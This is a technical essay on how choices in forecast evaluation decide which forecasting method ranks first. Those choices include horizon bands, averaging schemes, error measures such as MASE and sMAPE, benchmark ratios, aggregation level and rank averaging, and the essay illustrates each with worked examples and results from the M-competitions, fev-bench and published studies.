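A rolling-origin test gives every method a separate error at each horizon. To rank the methods, forecasters usually average these errors over a horizon band, such as 1 to 6 months ahead. If one method is better at short horizons and another at long ones, the ranking depends on where the band ends and how the forecaster averages the errors. A longer test does not remove this dependence, even with unlimited data.

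### Two forecasts that change places

Suppose a series follows a stationary first-order autoregression with mean 0 and variance 1, in which each value is 0.8 times the previous value plus independent noise. Values h periods apart then have a correlation of 0.8ʰ.

One simple forecast repeats the last value, and another always predicts the mean. Their expected squared errors at horizon h are

last value: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8ʰ = 2(1 − 0.8ʰ)

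mean: 1

| Horizon | Last value | Mean | Last value, averaged from horizon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 1.48 | 1 | 1.02 |

The last value is the better forecast up to horizon 3, and the mean is better from horizon 4. But the last value still has the lower average error over horizons 1–4 and 1–5, because its large advantage at the shortest horizons outweighs its disadvantage at horizons 4 and 5. Over horizons 1–6, the mean has the lower average error, at 1 compared with 1.02 for the last value.

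Even over the same six horizons, the winner depends on the type of average. Forecasters often divide a method's error by a benchmark's error at each horizon and take the geometric mean of the ratios, here the sixth root of their product. With the mean forecast as the benchmark, the result is 0.93, so the last-value forecast wins. The ratio of 0.4 at horizon 1 would offset a ratio of 2.5 at another horizon in a geometric mean, but only 1.6 in an ordinary average. If the forecaster instead counts the horizons at which each forecast has the smaller error, the two tie at three each.

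None of these summaries shows the crossing. A forecaster who saw only the averages of 1.02 and 1 would think the choice hardly mattered, but at horizon 1 the mean's error is two and a half times the last value's. Using the last value for horizons 1–3 and the mean for horizons 4–6 would reduce the average to 0.85. The errors by horizon also suggest that the last value loses its relevance gradually, so the forecaster can improve on both forecasts by multiplying the last value by 0.8ʰ. The expected squared error is then 1 − 0.8²ʰ, which is lower than both of the others at every horizon and averages 0.72.

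### The influence of long horizons

An ordinary average weights every horizon equally, but the horizons with the largest errors influence the result most. This effect is stronger with squared errors than with absolute errors. Suppose the monthly changes in a series are independent and normally distributed around zero, and a forecaster repeats the last value. The expected squared error is then proportional to the horizon. Over a band of 1 to 18 months, the first six months contribute 12% of the total and the last six contribute 54%. The expected absolute error grows only with the square root of the horizon, so the shares are about 20% and 45%.

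David Pack, a statistician at Union Carbide, gave a real example in the comments that Armstrong and Lusk collected on the M-Competition. He used a well-known series of monthly airline passenger numbers and forecast three years ahead. From one origin, the mean squared errors for the first, second and third years were 138, 363 and 515. Half of the 36-month average came from the third year and only 14% from the first. Reducing the first-year error by a third would have lowered the average by less than 5%.

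Percentage errors often grow more slowly as the horizon lengthens. *Forecasting model selection through out-of-sample rolling horizon weighted errors* (Poler and Mula, 2011) reprints the results for the 1,428 monthly series in the M3-Competition. The Theta method's error was 11.2% at one month and 18.2% at eighteen, so the long horizons had more influence on the average than the short ones but did not dominate it.

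Errors from the same origin also tend to be large or small together, so averaging over more horizons steadies a score less than it would if the errors were independent. Pack repeated his forecasts from seven successive monthly origins. The average error varied between origins by a factor of 2.4 over 12 months and 3.8 over 36 months. Pack concluded that competitions should use more origins rather than more horizons.

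Robert Carbone, who had taken part in the M-Competition, replied that more origins made little difference. With one origin for each of 111 series, the average one-step error was 10.3% for the Box-Jenkins procedure and 9.8% for Carbone's own method, AEP. When he and Allan Andersen moved the origin through the hold-out, which gave 1,528 errors per method, the averages became 9.8% for Box-Jenkins and 10.2% for AEP. The changes are small, as Carbone said, but they put Box-Jenkins ahead of AEP.

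Pack's results describe the score of a single method. Comparisons between methods are more stable, which helps explain why Fildes and Petropoulos could successfully select methods by average error.

### Bands that share the same errors

Published tables often give averages over nested bands, such as 1–4, 1–6 and 1–8. Horizons 1 to 4 belong to all three, so a method that wins all three bands has not won three separate tests. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the measured difference between them at each horizon is independent, normally distributed noise. One of the two will win all three bands 69% of the time, compared with 25% if the bands had no errors in common. If the noise at any two horizons instead has a correlation of 0.5, one method will win all three bands 88% of the time.

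The shop's second year is an extreme case. The drift model has a lower mean absolute error than the naive forecast over horizons 1–2, 1–3 and so on up to 1–11, and a higher one only over 1–12. Yet its error was smaller in just six of the twelve months, and larger in every month from the ninth onward. Its early lead was large enough to keep its average error lower through month 11.

Readers can undo the nesting with some arithmetic. Multiplying each average by its number of horizons gives a total, and subtracting one total from the next leaves the errors for the added months. For months 7 and 8, for example,

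average over 7–8 = (8 × average over 1–8 − 6 × average over 1–6) / 2

The table does this for Theta and the commercial program ForecastPro, which had the two lowest average errors among the M3 methods that Poler and Mula list. The figures are symmetric percentage errors, which express each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the observation.

| Published band | Theta | ForecastPro | Months added | Theta | ForecastPro |
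|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 11.53 | 11.70 | 1–4 | 11.53 | 11.70 |
| 1–6 | 11.78 | 11.82 | 5–6 | 12.28 | 12.06 |
| 1–8 | 12.13 | 12.06 | 7–8 | 13.18 | 12.78 |
| 1–12 | 12.50 | 12.46 | 9–12 | 13.24 | 13.26 |
| 1–15 | 13.11 | 13.09 | 13–15 | 15.55 | 15.61 |
| 1–18 | 13.85 | 13.86 | 16–18 | 17.55 | 17.71 |

ForecastPro's whole advantage over Theta comes from months 5 to 8, although the published bands suggest that it is the better choice for plans of 8, 12 or 15 months. In months 9 to 15 the two methods are equal to within the rounding of the published averages, and after month 15 Theta is slightly better. The differences are so small that even this pattern may be due to chance.

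Spyros Makridakis, who organised the M-Competition, met a similar problem when he summarised its results in a reply to the commentators. He counted how often each method came first or second in the competition's tables. As he acknowledged, this count gives a win at one period ahead the same weight as a win on the average of all forecasts, although that average already includes the one-period forecasts.

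### What the M-Competition found by horizon

Makridakis and colleagues also described which methods did well at different horizons, using mainly the 111 series that every method had forecast.

| Periods ahead | Methods that did well | Series in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Simple, Holt, Brown and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing | 111 |
| 3–6 | Holt, Brown and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, and Parzen's method | 111 |
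| 7–18 | Lewandowski's method | 91 for horizons 7 and 8, then 68 |

Simple exponential smoothing predicts no growth. The Holt and Brown versions add a straight-line trend, and Holt-Winters also models the seasonal pattern. Emanuel Parzen's method uses one autoregression to remove long-lasting patterns and then models what remains. Rudolf Lewandowski's FORSYS system flattens the trend as the forecasts reach further ahead.

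In his reply, Makridakis similarly reported that simple smoothing was best at one period ahead, Parzen's method at four, and Lewandowski's from six onward. His comparison of pairs of methods shows how an overall average can mislead. Lewandowski's method did worse than most of the others at one period ahead, but on the average of all forecasts it was the only method that a combination of six simpler methods did not beat significantly. A stock manager who looked only at the overall result could easily have chosen Lewandowski's method for one-month forecasts.

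Everette Gardner attributed Lewandowski's success to the flattening trend. Most other methods extended past growth in a straight line and overshot at long horizons. Fitting models to one-step errors seems to have mattered less. The organisers refitted Holt's method separately for each horizon up to 18, and the forecasts were not significantly more accurate than those from the ordinary one-step fit.

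Robert Fildes, another participant, reported that Gwilym Jenkins had argued that in theory forecasters needed to look only at one-step errors. This is reasonable if one of the methods matches the true process. In the autoregression above, the forecast of 0.8ʰ times the last value is best at every horizon, and the crossing occurs only between two forecasts that are both wrong. Fildes answered that relative accuracy in the competition did change with the horizon, which he attributed to parameters that change over time.

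The evidence for these changes is suggestive at best. Makridakis and colleagues compared the average ranks of the leading methods with that of simple exponential smoothing and, across all the data, found no difference significant at the 1% level at any horizon. Makridakis presented the conclusions in his reply as hypotheses. The idea that trends should flatten is the best supported, because it has a plausible explanation and Gardner's damped trend later did well on the same data.

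### Series that drop out of wide bands

In the full M-Competition, as in the subset, the yearly series drop out after horizon 6 and the quarterly series after horizon 8, so a wider band changes the mix of series as well as the horizons.

This alone can create an apparent crossing. Suppose that, at every horizon, method A has an error of 10% on yearly series, 12% on quarterly series and 13% on monthly series, while method B's errors are 20%, 12% and 11%.

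| Horizons | Series | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1,001 | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| 7–8 | 820 | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| 9–18 | 617 | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| 1–18, all errors | | 12.6% | 11.8% |

Method A is better for yearly data and method B for monthly data at every horizon, even though A looks like the better short-range method and B the better long-range one.

A similar effect probably influenced the competition's results. Simple exponential smoothing predicts no growth, so it did badly on the yearly series, many of which have strong trends. It did relatively well on the monthly series. When the yearly series drop out after horizon 6, the method's average error therefore improves relative to the trend methods, which would hide some of its weakness at long horizons.

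The bands also mix different lengths of time. Horizon 6 is half a year for a monthly series and six years for a yearly one. Reporting each frequency separately is the simplest way to fix both problems. The M3 figures for Theta and ForecastPro cover only monthly series, so the same series appear at all 18 horizons, and the crossings between the two methods cannot come from a change in the mix of series.

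### Weights set by the decision

Pack objected that averages over horizons "mix apples and oranges". Makridakis replied that accountants do something similar when they report the total sales of a company that makes tables, chairs and refrigerators. This comparison supports Pack as much as Makridakis. Accountants can add tables to refrigerators because prices convert both into money. To add errors at different horizons, a forecaster similarly needs to know what an error costs at each one. An equally weighted average is right only if that cost is the same throughout the band.

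Suppose a retailer buys half of its stock six months ahead, 30% three months ahead and the remaining 20% one month ahead. The cost of an error is proportional to its square and to the share of stock bought at that horizon. If the retailer's sales follow the autoregression, the weighted error of the last-value forecast is

0.5 × 1.48 + 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 1.11

The mean's weighted error is 1, so the retailer should use the mean. A second retailer buys 20% six months ahead, 30% three months ahead and 50% one month ahead. For this retailer, the last value has a weighted error of 0.79 and is the better choice. Horizons 2, 4 and 5 have no weight for either retailer, because neither buys anything based on those forecasts.

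Poler and Mula propose a general score of this kind:

score = Σ μ(h) × λ(a) × |e|^π(h)

Here e is a forecast error, h is the horizon and a is the forecast's age, or how long ago the forecaster made it. The weights μ and λ each add up to 1 and let a forecaster emphasise certain horizons and give old forecasts less influence. The power π(h) is at least 1, and a higher power penalises large errors more heavily. The power can differ between horizons, but if some errors are squared and others are not, measuring sales in dozens instead of single units changes the errors' relative influence and could change which method ranks first.

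A firm that makes steel products for construction uses the score to choose among 24 forecasting models for tens of thousands of series. It forecasts 12 months ahead and sets the weights according to the product family and the decisions that depend on the forecasts. Poler and Mula report that the score led to more accurate forecasts than other selection criteria did, and that its choices generally matched those an expert would have made. They give no figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

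They also tested the score on the monthly M3 series, using it to choose between a weighted moving average and a classical method that separates trend from seasonality. The average error over 18 months was 13.31%, lower than Theta's 13.85%. When they chose between the same two methods by one-step error, the result would have ranked only 17th. However, they appear to have set the weights by minimising the error on the same 18 months used for the final scores, which none of the original competitors could do. The result is therefore little evidence of how weights chosen in advance would perform. They also chose the weights for accuracy, not to reflect anyone's costs.

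A forecaster should set the weights before seeing the results. If two methods each win at least one horizon, some weights will favour the first method and others the second, so a forecaster who sets the weights afterwards can choose the winner.

### Reporting errors by horizon

Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, argue that a single average over time steps, horizons and series hides differences that matter to users. They compared 24 methods on 75,797 series, forecasting 12 months ahead for monthly data and 4 quarters ahead for quarterly data. NHITS, a neural network, had the lowest average error and was also the most accurate at the last horizon, but automatic versions of exponential smoothing and Theta were the most accurate one step ahead.

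A firm that reorders every month would therefore have reason to ignore the overall winner. But Cerqueira and colleagues report separate results only for the first and last horizons, so a firm that plans six months ahead cannot tell which group of methods to prefer.

The M3 results contain an even larger change in rank, for rule-based forecasting, an expert system that uses 99 rules to combine four simple methods. Among the 24 methods that Poler and Mula list from the competition, it ranked 22nd at one month, first at eighteen months and sixth on the average over all 18 months. Its sixth place is a poor guide for anyone who needs a forecast one month or eighteen months ahead.

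A useful report therefore gives the error and the number of series at each horizon beside any average. A graph is often better than a table for this because, as Lola Lopes pointed out, readers can see how errors grow with the horizon instead of working it out number by number.

A single average is enough to compare two methods when one has the lower error at every horizon, because that method will also have the lower average over any band and with any positive weights. In a 2026 comparison on marketplace data, for instance, the ranking barely changed between 6 and 12 months. An average can also be enough to rule out the weakest candidates. Pack noticed that the M-Competition methods with poor averages over horizons 1–12 fell even further behind at horizons 15 and 18.

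A single average is also enough when it is proportional to the cost of the errors, even if the ranking of the methods changes with the horizon. Suppose a firm hires temporary staff for each of the next six months and cannot change the contracts later. If every misjudged position costs the same in any month, the total cost is proportional to the mean absolute error over horizons 1–6, so the firm can compare methods on that average alone. If it could revise the contracts every month, errors at long horizons would matter less and should get less weight.

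The average is the wrong measure if errors in different months can cancel out. Suppose a firm buys four months of stock in one delivery. One method's forecasts are 3 units too low every month, so the order is 12 units short. Another method's forecasts are alternately 5 too low and 5 too high. Its mean absolute error is larger, but the order is exactly right. The firm should therefore score each method on its error in the four-month total. Poler and Mula mention earlier work by Weiss and Anderson, who adjusted forecasting models to minimise errors in such cumulative forecasts. For the shop's annual supply contract, the drift model would have led to an order 81 units too large, and the naive forecast to one 75 units too small.

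## Combining different error measures into one score

Averaging over horizons gives each model one figure per error measure. Competitions and leaderboards often use several measures, and when these rank the models differently, many organisers average the measures as well to choose a winner. This is a problem because each measure is lowest for a different forecast, so the measures are not just imperfect readings of the same quality.

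### The best forecast for each measure

Suppose a shop will sell 1, 2 or 9 units of a spare part next month, each with a probability of one third. Three forecasters all know this. The first predicts the mean, which is 4, the second predicts the median, which is 2, and the third predicts 1. Their expected scores are:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute percentage error |
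|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.7 | 3.33 | 152% |
| 2 | 16.7 | 2.67 | 59% |
| 1 | 21.7 | 3.00 | 46% |

Each forecaster wins on one measure, although none of them knows more than the others.

A small increase in a forecast raises the absolute error for every outcome below it and lowers the error by the same amount for every outcome above it. These changes cancel when outcomes above and below are equally likely, so the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. Squared error gives distant outcomes more influence, and the best forecast is the mean. Percentage error gives low outcomes more influence, because a miss of one unit is a 100% error if the shop sells 1 but only an 11% error if it sells 9. The best forecast is then the median after weighting each outcome by one over its size. If sales of 1, 2 and 9 are equally likely, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.11, and the best forecast is 1 because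 it has more than half of the total weight.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) derives these results for general distributions, and *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020) raises the issue in a commentary on the M4 competition. Gneiting also simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. In the simulation, a "statistician" who knows the process predicts the true mean each day, an "optimist" always predicts 5, and a "pessimist" always predicts 0.05.

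| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by outcome | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error, and to win on all four measures she would have had to submit four different forecasts. For absolute error she should have multiplied her prediction by 0.455, which would have lowered her score to 0.86. For percentage error she should have predicted almost zero every day. Gneiting therefore recommends that anyone who requests a forecast either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

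This also happens with real data. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes a disease forecasting case in which a naive method beat a statistical model on both absolute and percentage error. The model's forecasts were means, which are the best choice only for squared error.

The conflict is greatest for products that rarely sell. If a part sells 10 units in one month out of four and none in the others, always predicting zero gives a mean absolute error of 2.5, while predicting the mean gives 3.75. A shop that chose forecasts by absolute error would never stock the part. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, found a corresponding pattern at the Chinese retailer JD.com. On series with many zeros, models trained on squared error predicted too much, and models trained on absolute error predicted too little.

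For many other series the choice matters less. If the possible outcomes are symmetric, the mean and the median are the same. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which different measures gave only slightly different average rankings. An older paper, *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that there was little evidence that using the same measure for fitting and scoring would change how methods compare. Forecasters can probably rely on these findings for smooth, roughly symmetric data, but less so for spare-parts demand.

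### Percentage, scaled and relative errors

Percentage, scaled and relative errors all remove units by division, and the choice of divisor affects which series and which kinds of miss have the most influence.

Percentage errors are popular in business. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 that Gneiting summarises, 44% to 52% of respondents used them, compared with 6% to 10% for squared errors. Percentage errors are undefined when an outcome is zero, and they penalise high forecasts more than low ones. If sales cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Percentage errors also only make sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. A forecast of 12°C on a day that reaches 10°C is 20% too high, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit is only 7% too high.

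The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides each absolute error by the average of the outcome and the forecast. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, show that it gives a forecast that is too high a smaller error than one that is too low by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 50/125 = 40%, and a forecast of 50 has an error of 50/75 = 67%. If the outcome is zero, every positive forecast has an error of 200%, however close it is.

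The M4 version of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast error by the average change from the same season a year earlier, so it is infinite for a series that repeats exactly every year. Castle and colleagues set the score to zero for such series, which treats any forecast as perfect.

When a series grows by a steady percentage, the MASE of a forecast depends on how much past data the series has. Suppose sales grow by 10% a year and a forecaster predicts that next year will equal this year. With 10 years of past data, the MASE of this forecast is 1.6. With 30 years it is 3.1, because the small changes of the early years reduce the average change by which MASE divides the error. The percentage error is the same in both cases, but the longer series has about twice the influence on an average of MASEs.

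A relative error calculated for a single forecast is infinite or undefined whenever the benchmark is exactly right, as the naive forecast is whenever a value repeats. Even without exact hits, such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, so their average may not converge as more forecasts are added. Averaging each model's errors first and then dividing one average by the other is safer, but it requires several forecasts for each series.

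### Why ratios need a geometric mean

Taking the ordinary average of error ratios over tasks can rank two models differently depending on which one is the benchmark. Suppose model A has errors of 5 and 20 on two tasks, and model B has an error of 10 on both. With B as the benchmark, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A appears to be 25% worse than B. With A as the benchmark, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B appears to be 25% worse than A.

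The geometric mean of the ratios is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever model is the benchmark. For any third model C as the benchmark,

geometric mean of A/C ÷ geometric mean of B/C = geometric mean of A/B

If each model's errors are divided by a benchmark's errors and the ratios are combined with a geometric mean, changing the benchmark cannot change the ranking, because the benchmark's errors cancel when two models are compared. Fleming and Wallace argued for geometric means in 1986. In 2013, Davydenko and Fildes recommended the geometric mean of ratios of mean absolute errors as an alternative to the MASE.

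A geometric mean measures proportional improvement, which may not be what a user needs. In the example, A's errors add up to 25 and B's to 20. If both tasks use the same units and each unit of error matters equally, B is the better model, even though the geometric mean ranks them equal. Geometric means suit collections of tasks whose errors can't be measured on a common scale, such as forecasting electricity demand and hospital admissions.

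Geometric means are also sensitive to ratios near zero. If a model's error on one of 100 tasks is a ten-thousandth of the benchmark's, that task alone reduces the geometric mean by 9%. An error of exactly zero would reduce it to zero, regardless of the model's errors on the other 99 tasks.

### The M4 competition's overall weighted average

The M4 competition covered 100,000 series, 95% of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. Its rules, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, scored point forecasts by an overall weighted average. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) give the calculation in their paper on the results:

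1. For each series, average the method's sMAPE over all horizons, and do the same for its MASE.
2. Average each measure over all the series.
3. Divide each average by the corresponding figure for Naive2, a naive forecast with an adjustment for seasonality.
4. Take the ordinary average of the two ratios.

Because the errors are averaged before the division, a series that Naive2 forecasts exactly does not cause a division by zero. The two measures are also more compatible than squared and percentage errors would be, since both are based on absolute errors. Their correlation across the M4 methods was about 0.9.

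The last step is harder to defend, because dividing by Naive2's scores and then averaging amounts to adding the two measures with weights that depend on Naive2. If Naive2 had done worse on the MASE, the MASE would have counted for less in every model's score.

The spare-part forecasts show that the choice of benchmark can change which forecast ranks higher. Suppose a competition uses the M4 method of averaging error ratios, applied to squared and percentage error. With the forecast of 4 as the benchmark, the forecast of 2 scores (16.7/12.7 + 59/152) / 2 = 0.85 and beats the forecast of 1, which scores 1.01. With the forecast of 1 as the benchmark, the forecast of 2 scores 1.02 and loses to the forecast of 1, which scores 1.00. A geometric mean of the two ratios would rank the forecast of 2 first in both cases.

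It would still mix targets. With the forecast of 4 as the benchmark, a forecast of about 2.07 gets the lowest possible M4-style score. That forecast minimises neither measure, and a shop would have no reason to want it unless its own costs combined the two measures with the same weights.

Averaging over series raises a separate problem, because a few very large errors can dominate the mean. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, recalculated the score for the ten best methods using medians instead of means. The official winner, a hybrid method by Slawek Smyl of Uber, then scored 0.8048, and the runner-up, a combination of methods by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, scored slightly better, at 0.8037. The difference is too small to establish that the second method is better, but it shows that first place depended on how the organisers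 averaged.

Egrioglu and Fildes prefer the median because the errors are so skewed, which is a good reason if the aim is to describe a typical series. But the median ignores how badly a method fails on its worst series, so a firm that pays for those failures should keep the mean. Other uses would need a different measure, such as accuracy in predicting whether a series will rise or fall. The entry by Doornik, Hendry and Castle ranked ninth by the official score but second among the ten on that measure.

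### The skill score in fev-bench

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, present a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, mainly for pretrained models, and average over tasks geometrically. The benchmark forecast is the seasonal naive, which repeats the value from the same season in the previous cycle. With E(r) for a model's error on task r and B(r) for the seasonal naive's error, the score is

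skill score = 1 − (E(1)/B(1) × E(2)/B(2) × … × E(R)/B(R))^(1/R)

where R is the number of tasks. Before multiplying, the team replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. This limits the effect of a near-perfect score on one task, but the benchmark no longer cancels exactly if any ratio reaches a limit.

The leading model, Chronos-2, has a skill score of 35.5% on the MASE, so its typical error is 64.5% of the seasonal naive's. TiRex has a skill score of 30.0%, so its typical error is 70.0% of the seasonal naive's. If the limits don't affect either score, Chronos-2's typical error is 0.645/0.700 = 92% of TiRex's. That is 8% lower, whereas subtracting the skill scores gives 5.5%. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which also developed Chronos-2.

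Shchur and colleagues chose not to combine conflicting measures within a task, because it would be unclear what the models should be optimized for. They publish one table for the MASE and another for the scaled quantile loss, which scores predictions of nine quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% level. Chronos-2 leads both, but the order lower down differs, which a combined score would have hidden. CatBoost beats the neural network TFT on the MASE, with skill scores of 23.7% and 20.5%, but loses on the quantile loss, with 23.0% against 32.2%. CatBoost is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only a single number for each month, and TFT for someone who sets safety stocks from the upper quantiles.

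The geometric mean is used only to combine scores across tasks, and each task's MASE is still an ordinary average over series and horizons. A few series with small past changes, and therefore small divisors, can dominate that average. The team checked that no task had divisors close to zero.

Some ratios are also based on another model's errors. If a model fails on a task, the team uses the seasonal naive's error, which makes the ratio 1. If a developer reports that a model's training data overlapped with a task, the team uses the error of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model. The team did this for 28% of Moirai-2.0's tasks, so that model's skill score of 27.2% partly reflects the performance of Chronos-Bolt, which scored 26.5%. The substitution matters little for the other models, whose ranking stayed the same when the team left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any of their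 developers had reported an overlap.

### Levels or changes

Even with one series and one error measure, the ranking of two methods can depend on whether we compare their forecasts of the series' level or of its changes. Clements and Hendry (1993) showed this for squared error in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*.

Suppose two models forecast sales for the next two months. Each model's error in the first month's level equals its error in the first change, because the starting level is known. Its error in the second month's level is the sum of its errors in both changes.

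| Model | Errors in changes | Mean squared error | Errors in levels | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1.00 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8, 1.6 | 1.60 |

B is more accurate when the forecasts are scored on changes, but A is more accurate when the same forecasts are scored on levels. In levels, A's second error cancels its first, while B's errors accumulate. The reversal requires at least two horizons, since one-step errors are identical in both forms. It also occurs with absolute errors, which average 1 for A and 0.8 for B on changes, but 0.5 for A and 1.2 for B on levels.

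Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that is the same in both forms, the generalised forecast-error second moment. For one series and two horizons it is

(mean of e₁²) × (mean of e₂²) − (mean of e₁e₂)²

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors at horizons 1 and 2 and the means are over forecast origins. For more horizons or variables, the measure is the determinant of the matrix of all such mean products. Switching from changes to levels adds one row and column of the matrix to another, which leaves the determinant the same.

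Suppose A's errors in changes, over many origins, have a mean square of 1 at both horizons, and the product of the errors at the two horizons averages −0.8. For B, the mean square is 0.64 at both horizons and the product averages 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, changes | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Mean squared error, levels | 0.70 | 1.46 |
| Clements–Hendry measure, changes | 0.36 | 0.16 |
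| Clements–Hendry measure, levels | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The new measure ranks B first in both forms. However, a firm that orders stock two months ahead would do much better with A, whose mean squared error for the second month's level is 0.4, against 2.28 for B. B ranks first because the measure counts only the part of the second error that cannot be predicted from the first, but a firm that must order before seeing the first error is affected by the whole of the second.

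A closely related objection is that the measure gives too much weight to one-step errors. *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations* (Hendry and Martinez, 2016) attributes this objection to Robert Engle and others. If the forecaster knows the true model, the one-step errors alone determine the ranking at all horizons. Hendry and Martinez reply that this is also true of an ordinary total of squared errors, and that it no longer holds once parameters have to be estimated.

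They accept a second objection, that the measure needs many forecasts. It falls to zero for every model if the number of variables times the number of horizons exceeds the number of origins. The wholesaler's 49 origins would be enough for one series at 12 horizons but not for five series together. The M4 competition had only one origin per series, too few to use the measure on a single series. Hendry and Martinez propose an estimate that still works with few origins and usually ranked the forecasts correctly in their simulations.

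Fildes (1995), in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objects that the proposal ignores other criteria for a good measure, and that earlier empirical work had found squared error unsuitable for comparing methods across series. Hendry (2008) concedes in a later survey, *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, that the case for a measure unaffected by such rewriting is "not compelling". Most forecasters can avoid the problem by asking what their decision depends on. A central bank with an inflation target should score changes in prices, while a firm with a fixed budget for next year should score price levels.

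### Totals or individual customers

A firm can also score its forecasts for each customer or product separately, or only for their total. The best separate forecasts may not add up to the best forecast of the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of two unrelated products whose sales have the same skewed distribution, with a mean of 2. The forecasts with the lowest expected squared error are 2 for each product and 4 for the total. The forecasts with the lowest expected percentage error are 0.69 for each product and 2.67 for the total, which is nearly twice the sum of the two product forecasts.

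Islam and Mohammed (2026) measured how much the choice of level can change a ranking in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. Both work for Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and they used its monthly transactions from January 2021 to July 2026. They compared 25 methods, including six pretrained models, which all forecast the next six months at each origin. The firm's own baseline takes the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

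| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Methods | 19 | 25 |
| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Error measure | Absolute errors as a share of total value | Root mean squared scaled error |
| Baseline's rank | 2nd | 23rd |
| Methods significantly better than the baseline | 0 | 19 |

Both columns use the same transactions, but the methods, origins and error measure differ. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and eight origins. The baseline still ranked second on the total, and it ranked 17th for individual customers. Scoring the total with the scaled measure moved the baseline up to first. Large customers do not explain the result either, since weighting customers by spending moved the baseline only from 23rd to 20th of 25.

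The likely reason is that customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32%. Last year's figure therefore predicts the smooth seasonal total well but an erratic customer poorly. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers into five groups by size and scored each group's total, the baseline had already fallen to between 12th and 14th of 19, depending on the measure. Its exact rank on the market total is less certain because it is based on a single series. In the grouping exercise, which used slightly different forecast origins, the baseline ranked second on the total by one measure and fifth by two others.

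Field Nation's data are private, so outsiders cannot check these figures. But Islam and Mohammed also ran their procedure on public Walmart sales data, using seven simple methods. A baseline of the same type ranked first for total sales and last for sales of individual products in each store. On Australian tourism data, where even the individual series are smooth, the baseline again ranked first on the total and last on the individual series, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better than the baseline on those series.

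The horizon affected the rankings much less. For individual customers, the rankings over 6 and 12 months had a correlation of 0.98, and no method moved more than three places. This check left out one slow method and used five forecast origins instead of eight. Both horizons include the first six months, so the correlation probably overstates how well the rankings for early and late months agree.

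The ranking of methods depended on the choice of measure. Islam and Mohammed gave every method a prediction interval based on its own past errors and ranked the methods again by interval quality. The correlation with the point-forecast ranking was only 0.39, and for customers who buy rarely it was 0.02. On the Walmart data it was 0.89, and they could not explain the difference. LightGBM had a lower average scaled error than the baseline but did significantly worse in a test on the pooled absolute errors.

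Islam and Mohammed also describe a mistake they made in calculating a scaled error. The firm forecasts each customer by averaging the three methods that have done best for that customer so far. In the first analysis, this rule looked much worse than always using the baseline. They had divided the rule's root mean squared error by the seasonal naive's mean absolute error, but divided every other method's by the seasonal naive's root mean squared error. The mean absolute error is the smaller of the two, so the rule's score was too high. When they used the same divisor for every method, the rule's error was 23.5% lower than the baseline's.

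## Averaging ranks

Average errors depend on units, divisors and a few very large misses. Ranking the models on each task can avoid these problems because it uses only their order. A task may be a horizon, a series or a whole data set. The most accurate model gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. A model's mean rank is the average of its ranks over the tasks, so lower is better.

Two related scores count wins. Percentage better is the share of tasks on which a model has a smaller error than one particular rival. In the M-Competition, Makridakis and colleagues reported how often each of four reference methods (two naive forecasts, the Box-Jenkins procedure and Winters' exponential smoothing) beat the others. The win rate covers all rivals, and Shchur and colleagues define it for fev-bench as the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with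 a tie counting as half a win.

On any task, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it. With M models, this gives

win rate = (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

A model with a mean rank of 2 among five models therefore has a win rate of 75%. The win rate falls linearly as the mean rank rises, so both scores rank the models in the same order.

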